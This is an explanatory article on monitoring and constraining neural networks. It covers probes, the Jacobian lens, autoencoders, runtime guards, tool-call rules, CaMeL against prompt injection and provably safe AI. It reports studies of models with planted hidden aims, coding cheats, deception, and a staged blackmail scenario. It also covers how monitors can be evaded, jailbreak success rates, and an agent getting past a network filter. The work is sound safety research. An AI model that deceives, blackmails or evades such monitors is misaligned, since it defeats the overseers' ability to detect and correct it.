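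A network's behaviour can change without affecting these measurements. Changing the last neuron's weights from (1, 1) to (1, −1) in the original network leaves that layer's norm and singular value the same, but the network no longer computes the distance. Conversely, multiplying all of a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 changes the norms but not the network's behaviour.

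Singular values can prove a limit on how much a network magnifies a change in its input. A layer can't magnify a change by more than its largest singular value, and ReLU never magnifies one, so the limit is the product of the layers' largest singular values. For the original distance network the limit is 2.8, while the true maximum is 1.4. For the faulty network the limit is about 40, because of the weight of 20. But in deep networks the limit is usually too high to be useful. With 60 layers that could each double a change, it exceeds a billion billion.

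### Statistics of activations

A monitor can also record the range of each activation on a sample of trusted inputs and raise an alarm when an activation later leaves its range. The third neuron is active so rarely that about 60% of 100-pair samples would never activate it. A monitor built from one of those samples would raise an alarm the first time the neuron became active, even though nobody knew what the neuron was for. With a much larger sample, the monitor would probably record some activity and treat it as normal.

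An alarm that goes off when activations leave their usual range only means that an input is unusual. A large model has so many activations that some will leave that range on almost any new kind of input.

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic presented a measurement that is easier to interpret, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It turns the activations in a layer into a list of words, without using labelled examples:

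1. Run the network on 1,000 texts and calculate how a small change to each activation in the layer would affect the activations in the last layer, at the same point in the text and later.
2. Average the results into one matrix.
3. To read a set of activations, multiply them by this matrix, and then apply the network's own procedure for turning its last layer into a score for each word. List the words with the highest scores.

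For a layer with 4,096 activations, the matrix contains nearly 17 million numbers that nobody can interpret. But anyone who has the weights and the texts can recompute it, so an auditor doesn't have to trust the people who made it.

Gurnee and colleagues tested the lens on two models with planted misbehaviour. Earlier researchers had trained the first model to suit its answers to supposed biases in the system that scored them, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this aim. The words "reward" and "bias" regularly appeared among the lens's top 25 words just before the model answered, even when the question was 17 times 23. They never appeared in a version without the hidden aim. The second model had learned to cheat on coding tasks. On 40 ordinary coding requests, words such as "fake" and "secretly" often reached the lens's top ten for this model, but almost never did for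 a clean version.

The researchers also checked whether the model uses what the lens picks up. In a staged scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the chance to blackmail an executive, and words such as "fictional" appeared in the lens. When they removed the matching patterns from the activations, the model wrote that it was being tested in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none.

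These results are impressive, but the researchers knew which words to look for. Someone who didn't know would have to notice "bias" in one of many lists and guess why it was there. The lens also names only concepts that are single entries in the model's vocabulary, and the patterns it reads account for at most 10% of the variation in activations. Gurnee and colleagues warn that the lens might miss a well-practised misbehaviour. Suspicious words are a good reason to investigate, but finding none is only weak evidence that a model is safe.

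### One line and 188,416 numbers

A probe looks for one thing that people have chosen in advance. In its simplest form, it raises an alarm when

*w*·*h* > *t*

Here *h* is a list of activations, *w* is a list of weights of the same length, and *t* is a threshold. The dot means a weighted sum, as in a neuron. If *h* is (3, 1, 2) and *w* is (0.5, −1, 2), the total is 1.5 − 1 + 4 = 4.5, so a threshold of 4 would produce an alarm. In Python, this is

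`alarm = sum(a * b for a, b in zip(w, h)) > t`

To find *w*, people collect examples labelled "harmful" or "harmless", run the network on them and record the activations. A short training program starts with every weight in *w* at zero. It adds a small multiple of an example's activations to *w* when a harmful example scores too low, and subtracts a small multiple when a harmless one scores too high. After many rounds, people choose *t* to balance missed cases against false alarms, preferably using examples that weren't used to find *w*.

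Anyone can audit the line of Python, but *w* is harder to audit because it can contain so many weights. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model with 46 layers of 4,096 activations. A probe that reads all of them has 188,416 weights. It still needs only about 377,000 arithmetic operations for each token (a word or part of a word), compared with about 8 billion for a small separate language model.

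Someone who reads those weights can't tell whether the probe responds to harmful intent or to something that happened to accompany it in the examples. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that their harmful examples were all instructions, while their harmless ones included questions. A probe could have scored well by detecting question marks, so they removed the formatting differences before training one.

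### Familiar and unfamiliar data

Researchers usually rate probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. People will also use a monitor on inputs unlike its training examples, so its AUROC on unfamiliar data matters most.

Smith and colleagues trained their probe on 4,046 prompts and tested it on 3,850 from other collections, where it reached an AUROC of 0.999 (where 1 is perfect). Some of the test prompts contained jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's refusals) that the probe had not seen in training. Others only looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the words in a dangerous instruction.

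Deception seems harder to detect. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) trained probes on pairs of identical answers, where only the instructions made one honest and the other deceptive. Three of the five probes scored a perfect 1.000 on familiar data, and four scored above 0.95 on an unfamiliar set of the same type. But the best scored 0.706 on role-plays, where the deception was in the answer itself. A 2025 probe from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, had scored 0.964 on the same role-plays, but with a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B.

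Model size might explain the difference, as the paper suggests. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) points to another explanation, the variety of the training data. Deception probes that scored above 0.96 on clean benchmarks were fragile when the data changed. Once trained on more styles of text, they averaged 0.979 to 0.983 on styles they hadn't seen, both on a small model and on one nearly seven times as large. This is good evidence that variety helps, although a new style is a smaller change than a new kind of lie.

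Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) set harder tests in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, and used test sets that all differed from the training data. They also asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's language models, to judge the same prompts.

| Test | Plain probe | Windowed probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
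| Short attacks missed | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Attacks disguised by a language model missed | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |
| Ordinary short prompts wrongly flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |

The plain probe fails on long prompts because it averages its score over every token. If 50 tokens each score 10 and the rest score 0, the average is 5 in a prompt of 100 tokens but 0.001 in a prompt of 500,000. The windowed probe averages over ten tokens at a time and uses the highest result. Relying on the highest scores can cause false alarms, however. One design that did so caught every attack in a long prompt but also flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

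The windowed probe also contains a small neural network and ten sets of learned weights that determine which tokens count most. It is much more reliable than the plain probe on long prompts, but it can no longer be written as one readable line with a list of weights.

Google has put probes into the public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues got lower error by using a probe for the clear cases and a language model for the roughly 8% that were unclear.

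### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a monitor detects 99% of bad cases and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones, and one case in 10,000 is bad. Out of a million cases, 100 are bad and the monitor catches 99 of them. It also raises 9,999 false alarms on the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, about 1%, are real.

For half the alarms to be real, the monitor would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 10,000. A high AUROC doesn't guarantee good detection at such a strict threshold. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. It detected 56.8% of the bad runs with a false-alarm rate of 2% on harmless turns, but only 18.9% with a rate of 1%. These false-alarm rates are per turn. If the turns were independent, a harmless run of 20 turns would have an 18% chance of at least one false alarm even at the 1% rate.

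A second monitor helps a lot if it makes different mistakes. If it had the same error rates and examined only the 10,098 alarms, it would flag 98 of the real ones and about 100 of the false ones, so about half the remaining alarms would be real. The gain would be much smaller if both monitors failed on the same inputs.

In outline, Anthropic's system for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons uses a plain linear probe to score the activations during every conversation. When that score is high enough, a separate language model also scores the conversation, and the system combines the two scores. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores agreed less with a language model's scores than two language models' scores agreed with each other, which is why adding the probe helped.

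They first tested a probe alone on about 7,000 attempts to get past the safeguards, all by people whose attempts were not in the training data. About 1.4% succeeded. In a month's trial on real traffic, the probe in the full system passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system would have refused 0.05% of all traffic. About one alarm in 110 would therefore have led to a refusal. People then spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the full system and found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts.

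This is strong evidence for the combination, but not for a simple tool working alone, because the second stage is a language model. Even when the probe was tested alone, another language model had supplied its training labels, and language models graded whether attacks had succeeded. An auditor can't see this reliance on language models by reading the probe's rule, *w*·*h* > *t*.

### Finding concepts without labels

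A probe can find only the concepts that people have thought to collect examples of. Researchers hoped to find the rest with sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks trained to separate a model's concepts. A sparse autoencoder converts a layer's activations into a much longer list of numbers, called features, and then tries to reconstruct the activations from that list. It is trained to do this accurately while keeping as few features active as possible. People or language models then label each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it.

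Nobody has a list of the true concepts in a real language model, so it is hard to know how many an autoencoder has found. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore tested autoencoders on artificial data built from features the researchers had chosen, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features.

Smith and colleagues also tried autoencoder features on their harmful-intent task. A probe using a single feature couldn't fit the training examples. A probe using about 20 features could, but it did worse than the plain probe on unfamiliar data. They had expected it to do better, because a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. A plain probe also did worse when they trained it on the autoencoder's reconstructed activations, so the reconstruction had lost relevant information. They also mention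 that Apollo found plain probes better than autoencoder features for detecting deception.

The DeepMind team gave this research lower priority because of these findings and similar ones elsewhere. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that adding autoencoders to other methods brought no consistent improvement.

Marks argued that the DeepMind results came from the wrong test, because even a perfect list of a model's concepts might not beat an ordinary probe when people have good labelled examples. He thinks interpretability is more valuable where such examples are hard to get, such as when separating what a model believes from what it expects a person to believe. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that harmful intent is a concept people care about, and that a large gap in performance suggests the autoencoder failed to find it.

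Both points seem right. The results are strong evidence against using autoencoder features as alarms, but weaker evidence against using them to generate ideas. Smith and colleagues noticed the flaw in their examples because of a feature that responded to question marks, although researchers have since found such flaws with simpler methods.

### Models that describe activations

Some newer tools for reading activations answer in ordinary language. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. In one test, the model being examined had learned a game in which it gave hints about a secret word, "tree", without using it. The oracle identified both the word and the aim of the game.

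A natural language autoencoder describes activations in English without needing a question. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One writes a description of a set of activations, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains that both copies first train on summaries written by Claude, because training is otherwise unstable. After that, the reward for the copy that writes descriptions depends on how closely the reconstruction matches the original activations in direction. In the version that *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes, the reward ranges from 0 for a perfect match to −4 for the opposite direction.

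That reward doesn't require the description to be true. If the two copies came to use "winter" for something unrelated to winter, the reconstruction could be excellent even though the description was wrong.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) raises the further problem that an oracle might work out the original text from the activations and answer from that. It could then give correct answers without revealing anything a person couldn't learn by reading the text.

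*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) partly addresses this with an experiment. Researchers asked the model Qwen3-8B to identify facts that a text didn't state, such as which of nine native languages the writer of an English essay spoke. They gave it either the text or an autoencoder's descriptions of four to eight activations. The model did better with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 phrasings of the request, so recovering the text can't be the whole explanation.

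These autoencoders also work almost as well on lightly retrained versions of a model, which would help keep a monitor usable after updates. It is much less clear how well they would handle a new kind of misbehaviour.

### Trusting a reader that nobody can audit

An auditor can test whether a learned reader works by giving it cases with known answers, as researchers test code reviewers by planting defects in code. Inspecting the reader's weights can't establish that it works.

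*AuditBench* (2026) does this with models that have planted hidden behaviours. An AI agent tries to identify each model's hidden behaviour 16 times with each set of tools. If the agent does better with a reader than without it, that is evidence that the reader provides useful information. An auditor can check the score by comparing the agent's answers with the list of planted behaviours, without understanding how the reader produced its descriptions.

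The score's reliability depends on how many cases are planted and how they are chosen. If a reader finds all of 100 planted cases, an auditor can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 3% of such cases. To conclude with the same confidence that it misses fewer than one in 10,000, the auditor would need it to find all of about 30,000. Both figures apply to real cases only if those cases resemble the planted ones.

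Simple measurements of a network's internals may not work as a monitor. In Gurnee and colleagues' test on the model that cheated at coding, deceptive words appeared in the lens after the model had trained on documents describing the cheating but before it had practised any. The lens may therefore have been responding partly to the way the researchers planted the behaviour. Cheating might be harder to detect in a model that learned it without such documents. People can also train networks so that monitors of this kind miss what they are meant to detect, and a test on networks without such training wouldn't reveal this weakness.

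An oracle's opacity matters less when an auditor can confirm its findings independently. If an oracle's output indicates that a model is hiding the word "tree", the auditor can look for the word in the model's training data. When the oracle finds nothing, the auditor has no comparable finding to check.

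## Can a simple rule stop unsafe actions without understanding the network?

A small, trusted program can check a network's actions without anyone understanding how the network works inside. If the network drives a car, the program only has to work out whether the next command could lead to a crash. Engineers call this approach runtime assurance. They leave the network unverified and have the program check each command before it takes effect.

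### A simple controller in reserve

The computer scientist Lui Sha set out the idea in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. He later illustrated it with sorting in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Suppose a programmer has a slow, formally verified sorting program and a fast one too complicated to verify. The fast program is allowed to rearrange the list, but not to add, delete or change items. A checker then goes through the result once to confirm that it is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead. The final result is always correct, even if a person sorting by hand takes the place of the fast program.

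This works because a correct answer is easy to recognise. When a controller flies a plane, often nobody can tell whether a particular command is correct. Sha's solution, the Simplex architecture, only requires the plane to be able to recover afterwards. It has an untrusted high-performance controller, which could be a neural network, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a switch between them. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the rule for the switch, which in words is:

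action = the untrusted command, if the predicted next state is in *C*; otherwise, the simple controller's command

Here *C* is a set of states that meets two conditions:

1. No state in *C* is unsafe.
2. From every state in *C*, the simple controller can keep the system in *C*.

If the system starts in *C*, it stays there. At each step, either the untrusted command leads to another state in *C*, or the simple controller takes over while it can still keep the system in *C*. This requires no assumptions about the untrusted controller.

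The second condition is the important one. A car one metre from a wall and heading towards it at 20 m/s hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can stop it in time, so that state can't be in *C*. The size of *C* also limits how useful the system is. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) points out that the switch can only permit as much as engineers can certify for the simple controller. If engineers can prove that the simple controller is safe only at low speeds, the fast controller has to drive slowly too.

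Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a real example. Its normal controller is complex and was new with the aircraft. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the plane within the conditions the secondary one can handle.

### Fifty metres to stop

Suppose a neural network is driving a car at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The simple controller can only brake, at 5 m/s². A car that brakes at a constant rate *a* from speed *v* needs *v*²/2*a* to stop, which here is 400/10 = 40 m. If half a second passes between the guard's measurement and the moment the brakes take hold, the car covers another 10 m. The guard must therefore act by the time the obstacle is 50 m away. In Python, this is

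`command = BRAKE if distance <= 0.5*speed + speed**2/10 else network_command`

An auditor can read this line in a minute, but it is only as good as its numbers. Here is what happens if the guard acts when its distance reading is 50 m and one thing is different:

| What is different | Distance needed | Speed on reaching the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The road is wet, so the car brakes at only 2.5 m/s² | 90 m | 14 m/s |
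| The delay is a full second | 60 m | 10 m/s |
| The car is really doing 22 m/s | 59 m | 10 m/s |
| The network accelerates at 3 m/s² during the delay | 57 m | 8 m/s |
| The obstacle is really 45 m away | 50 m | 7 m/s |

Engineers can allow for all of these by making the guard act earlier, but a guard that always assumes a wet road would start braking at 90 m, making the car nearly useless in a town.

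The rule also assumes a stationary obstacle. Stopping takes four and a half seconds, so for an oncoming car approaching at 20 m/s, the guard would have to act at 140 m. If a pedestrian stepped out 30 m ahead, no rule could stop the car in time. The guard also needs a sensor to detect the obstacle. A radar can measure distance without a neural network, but if the guard gets its distances from a network that interprets camera images, the trusted base again includes an opaque system.

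### Shields for systems that learn by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a network tries actions, and training makes the ones that earn high rewards more likely. Some of these actions will be dangerous, so the network needs a guard both during and after training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) introduced a way to automatically generate such a guard, called a shield, from a specification.

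People write the specification in temporal logic, a notation for rules about sequences of steps. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a rule that a network must never choose a certain action three times in a row. To enforce this rule, a shield only has to count consecutive uses of the action and replace the third with a different action, such as turning right.

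Most safety rules also depend on the surroundings. To keep a robot from falling off a ledge, a shield must block the step over the edge and any earlier move after which the robot couldn't stop in time. The shield therefore needs a model of which actions are unsafe in which situations. The 2017 paper calls this requirement the method's main drawback, and says it is unavoidable whenever the permitted actions depend on the state of the environment. However, the model can be approximate, and it doesn't include the network, so people can retrain the network and keep the shield. In most of the paper's experiments, the shield also improved learning.

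### Aircraft that pull up by themselves

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes over from a pilot who is about to fly into the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes its simple controller as a fixed manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull. The untrusted controller is the human pilot. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) notes that Auto GCAS contains no machine learning.

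The success of Auto GCAS is good evidence that such a guard can work in a real aircraft, but weaker evidence that one would work for a network. Pilots seldom fly close to the guard's limits, but a network rewarded for speed in training might do so constantly, which would expose any error in where those limits are set.

The relevant aviation standard is F3269, from the standards organisation ASTM. The current version, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), lets developers use runtime assurance instead of establishing in advance that a complex function is safe. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) had already applied the 2017 version, written for unmanned aircraft, to learned components. The paper accepts that such a component may still behave unexpectedly, as long as this can't affect safety.

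Tests with networks have been more cautious. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) works out the safety requirements for a hypothetical flight in which a network steers an aircraft back into formation with another plane. A guard keeps the aircraft inside a set area and away from the other plane, and a human safety pilot is ready to take over from the network and the guard.

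### Rules for tool calls

A language-model agent acts through tools. To cancel a flight, for instance, it outputs a request such as `cancel_ticket` with a ticket number, and ordinary code carries it out. A guard can check every request before the code runs, using rules such as requiring that the ticket belong to the customer who is asking.

In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) examined 126 requirements for agents that handle airline bookings, a car's controls or medical records. They judged that fixed rules in ordinary code could enforce 74% of them, nearly all of them with simple checks. When the requirements were only in the agents' written instructions, GPT-4o and GPT-5 broke at least one enforceable requirement in 20% to 78% of tasks, depending on the model and the test. When a guard enforced the rules in code, the models broke none of these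 requirements, because the guard rejects any call that would break one.

The agents didn't become less useful. GPT-5's success rate as a car assistant rose from 59% to 72%, and the other tests showed smaller gains or no clear change. Hong and colleagues think this is because a blocked agent gets an error message with the reason and can then try something else. However, language models wrote the medical requirements, which might not match a hospital's own.

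The remaining 26% concerned tone, made-up information, following a procedure, or common sense. For example, one rule allows an agent to offer compensation only if the customer explicitly asks for it. A program could block compensation until the customer types the word "compensation", but it would then wrongly block compensation for a customer who wrote "I want my money back".

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, added a formal proof. Their guard for customer-service agents has 45 rules in 583 lines of Lean. It allows a call only if

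- at least one rule permits it,
- it meets every requirement that applies,
- no rule forbids it, and
- every check ran without an error, so missing data leads to a refusal.

A proof establishes that the guard's decisions always match the rules' meaning in temporal logic. At least 33 of the agents' forbidden calls took effect without the guard, and none did with it. Task success was 72.7% without the guard and 70.9% with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

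A second benchmark, which attacks agents with malicious instructions, shows how much protection can interfere with ordinary tasks. When the instructions came directly from the user, the guard reduced the attack success rate from 57.9% to 5.9%. But success on ordinary tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%, because in this experiment the guard let agents read records but not change them. In telecoms, where ordinary tasks rarely involved changing anything, success on those tasks stayed at about 75%.

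The guard also checks only tool calls, but an assistant can do harm without calling any tool, for example by giving medical advice that ignores a patient's allergy. In customer service and travel, attacks meant to cause harm through the text of the reply still succeeded 30.2% of the time with the guard, compared with 41.0% without it.

Sankar and colleagues' guarantee holds only if the rules are right, the program that supplies the facts (such as who owns a ticket) gets them right, and every consequential call goes through the guard. The last condition can fail in practice. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent got past a network filter.

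### Separating instructions from data

Even a call that obeys every rule may not have been the user's idea. An agent that reads a web page or an email may follow instructions in it, a problem called indirect prompt injection. Simon Willison proposed in 2023 that one model should plan and a different one should read untrusted text. Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) builds on this. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, it works like this:

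1. A planning model receives only the user's request and writes a short program in restricted Python.
2. A second model, which has no tools, extracts information from untrusted text when the program needs it.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It labels each value with where it came from and who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function looks at the call and the labels and allows or denies it.

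Suppose a user wants to email Julie a summary of meeting notes. The planning model writes a program that finds the notes, has the second model summarise them, and sends the result to Julie. If someone hid an instruction in the notes, the planning model never receives it, so the program has no step for carrying it out. Untrusted text can still influence the values the program uses, and the labels are there to address that problem. A policy can block the program from sending the notes to anyone who isn't allowed to read them.

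The planning model is still opaque. If it produces a plan that doesn't match the request, the interpreter will still carry it out as long as the policies allow it. The summary could also be misleading.

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, with comparable task performance. But performance fell more in a later study, *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), in which Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues gave CaMeL to every agent in teams that divide up a job. On a harder benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, the success rate fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 for the two strongest. A planner that must write its whole program before any data arrives can't adjust to what the data contains, though stronger models seem to cope better.

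In a separate test, CaMeL cut the average success rate of attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%. The remaining attacks succeeded because, even when each agent is protected, one agent's untrusted data can reach the next as if it were a trusted instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues' extended version also keeps untrusted data separate from trusted instructions between agents. It stopped every attack in the test but lowered the success rate on the professional tasks by about another three points.

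The drawbacks are greater for agents that operate a computer through its screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner wrote a program with branches for every screen that might appear. These programs contained about 41 tool calls on average, compared with 5 for AgentDojo. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models run without the separation. Misleading content on the screen could still send an agent down the wrong branch of its plan. Policies help little here, because the same click could log in or delete data, depending on what is at that point on the screen.

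### What a guard can measure

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) describes an assistant that must not transfer more than a set amount to any one recipient in a day, send anything once the user has withdrawn permission, or email personal information to anyone who isn't on an approved list. A program can enforce the first rule with a running total for each recipient, and the second with a single yes-or-no value. For the third, it can check the recipient against the list, but it can't reliably tell whether the email contains personal information. It can easily spot a phone number, but "the man in room 4 is the one from the news" identifies a patient without containing any pattern the program could search for.

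Ray also proves a limit that applies even to a guard with perfect information. If the guard must decide whether to allow each irreversible action before it happens, and must never block an agent that is following the rules, it can enforce only rules whose violation happens at a definite moment. It can't enforce "a confirmation eventually follows every payment", because it must allow or block the payment before there is any way to tell whether the confirmation will come.

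The braking guard avoids these difficulties because it can identify unsafe states from distance and speed alone and use physics to predict the next state. But an email that says "Yes, go ahead" may be harmless or disastrous, depending on the question it answers. Similarly, setting a program's time limit to zero could remove a pointless wait or disable a protection, depending on where the limit is used. To check these actions the way the braking guard checks a command, a guard would have to predict what people and other programs will do next, and some researchers propose modelling the whole world for this purpose. A language model or a probe could estimate whether an action is harmful, but without the braking guard's guarantee.

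A simple guard can limit the damage an agent does without judging what its actions mean. It can restrict the agent to one folder, cap its spending, or hold every email to a new address until a person approves it. Refusing an action is usually safe, since an unsent email rarely hurts anyone, but stopping an agent after it has deleted an old record and before it writes the new one leaves things worse than before.

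Someone also has to decide what the limits are. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for the safety and security of agents and found that 61% gave the agent no such limits. Another 24% gave only goals such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the term. Only five had general rules that a program or a person could check, and all five were for agents with a narrow job, such as changing airline bookings.

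## Can the property that matters be written down?

Once people have decided what a system must not do, they still have to state it in terms a checker can use. The requirement is usually about pedestrians, aircraft or patients, but a neural network verifier works only with the network's numerical inputs and outputs. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, in *Vehicle*, call this the embedding gap. People can prove properties of a car and properties of its neural network, but they have no practical general method for linking the two proofs.

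### From metres to input numbers

Daggitt and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car on a straight road six metres wide. A crosswind pushes the car sideways, a sensor measures its distance from the centre line, and a network uses the last two readings to correct its sideways velocity. The requirement is easy to understand. The car must stay on the road as long as the wind speed changes by at most 1 in each unit of time and every reading is within 0.25 m of the truth.

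The verifier receives two sets of inequalities instead. This is the first:

- 0.09375 ≤ *x*₀ ≤ 0.90625
- 0.09375 ≤ *x*₁ ≤ 0.90625
- 16*x*₀ − 8*x*₁ + *y*₀ ≤ 2.75

Here *x*₀ and *x*₁ are the network's inputs and *y*₀ is its output. The verifier searches for a case that satisfies either set, and the network passes if there is none.

It takes two steps to translate the requirement that the car stay on the road into these inequalities. First, an ordinary proof about the car, the wind and the sensor shows that the car stays on the road if the network obeys one rule. Whenever the current and previous readings are both within 3.25 m of the centre, the output plus twice the current reading minus the previous reading must lie between −1.25 and 1.25.

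Second, other code rescales each reading from the range −4 to 4 metres to the range 0 to 1 before the network receives it, so an input of *x* stands for 8*x* − 4 metres. The sum in the rule then becomes 16*x*₀ − 8*x*₁ + *y*₀ − 4. It breaks the lower limit when it is −1.25 or less, and adding 4 to both sides gives the 2.75 in the last inequality. The second set covers the upper limit.

If someone typed 2.57 instead of 2.75, the verifier would miss some violations, and few readers would notice. Engineers usually write such a property three times, for the training software, the verifier and the program that checks the proof about the car. They have to judge for themselves whether the three versions agree. With Vehicle, a language and compiler, they write the rule once, in metres, and the compiler produces all three versions, which makes it part of the trusted base.

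This works because a position is already a number. A network that reads camera images might receive a million pixel values, and nobody has a formula for which combinations show a pedestrian. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that the requirement can be easier to state for the whole car than for the network. "The car hits nobody" is about positions, so it doesn't need a definition of what a pedestrian looks like. But proving it requires a description of the street, the people in it and the car's sensors.

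### A model of the world

Dalrymple and colleagues want to build such descriptions for powerful AI systems in general. Their approach, Guaranteed Safe AI, has three parts:

- a **world model**, which describes mathematically what would happen as a result of the AI's output
- a **safety specification**, which defines the acceptable outcomes
- a **verifier**, which produces a proof or other quantitative guarantee that the output meets the specification, according to the world model

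Suppose an AI proposes a schedule for a power grid. The world model gives the load on each line, the specification sets a limit for each line, and the verifier proves that no load exceeds its limit for any demand within a stated range. The operators use the schedule only if the proof is valid, and they don't need to know how the AI came up with it.

Each part can be more or less rigorous:

| Part | A weak version | A strong version |
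|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can read | A model that someone has proved consistent with the laws of physics |
| Safety specification | Rules in ordinary language that an opaque AI interprets | Hand-written formal rules that cover safety comprehensively |
| Verifier | Improvised tests | A proved upper limit on the probability of failure |

Any guarantee depends on the world model being right, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for this dependence. If the model has a probability of at most *ε* of being wrong at each step, a plan that is provably safe in the model for *n* steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. For 1,000 steps, the guaranteed probability is only 37% if *ε* is one in a thousand, but 99.9% if it is one in a million. Someone has to justify the value of *ε*, and for most systems this would mean measuring how often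 the model had been wrong before, so the guarantee would still rest partly on testing.

People are especially hard to predict. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model should list everything a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and that the verifier should cover every case. This avoids modelling human minds, but the list can easily become too broad. If any pedestrian might step off the kerb at any moment, the verifier cannot prove that it is safe for a car to drive past one at 50 km/h.

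### An argument for proof

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that proof is the only guaranteed way to control AI that is more intelligent than people. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. If a system has a flaw, a sufficiently powerful AI may well find it, and a malicious one will exploit it.
2. If a safety property has no proof, there is some way to violate it.
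3. People therefore need systems with an explicit proof of safety, because an AI could manipulate any weaker evidence.
4. Proofs are hard to find but easy to check. One checker for the Metamath system has only about 300 lines of Python.
5. AI will soon be able to write both programs and proofs of their safety. People won't have to trust it, provided that it doesn't write the checker.
6. People can write the specifications, with help from AI.
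7. Secure hardware can refuse to run any program that lacks a valid proof.

If all this is right, people could control an AI however intelligent it became, because "it can't do what is provably impossible".

Tegmark and Omohundro expect most of the approved programs to be conventional code. A neural network would learn the task, and then an AI would rewrite what the network had learned as code that is easier to verify. They acknowledge that an AI might need human-level intelligence to rewrite its own knowledge this way, and by then it might be too late. Alternatively, a second AI could extract the algorithm from the first one's weights, but people have so far managed this only for very small networks.

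The prediction about AI writing proofs has held up well. In 2022 the best system cited could prove about 83% of a set of Metamath theorems, and by 2026 a general-purpose model had proved thousands of lemmas from the Iris library.

The second step is less secure. Tegmark and Omohundro base it on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. At best, the theorem connects proofs with flaws in a mathematical description of a system, but attackers can also use things the description leaves out. Dalrymple and colleagues note that people have hacked formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

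Writing the specifications may be even harder. Tegmark and Omohundro recount that for 15 years the code that prevented unauthorised launches of American nuclear missiles was 00000000. A proof that nobody could launch a missile without the code would have been valid throughout, but it would have given little assurance against unauthorised launches because the code was so easy to guess.

### Dickson's objections and the replies

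Andrew Dickson thinks the whole approach doesn't take enough account of the physical world. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), he gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had formally verified that bugs wouldn't make its landing software fail, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely, or even that a transistor wouldn't break. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to one analysis he cites, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk.

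Steve Omohundro replied in the comments on Dickson's essay that physicists already have a complete theory of everyday events, and that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify. Other commenters disputed how far fundamental physics can help anyone build a useful model of something like freezing water. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that even a perfect theory of physics wouldn't be enough. Whether a molecule is poisonous, for example, depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone.

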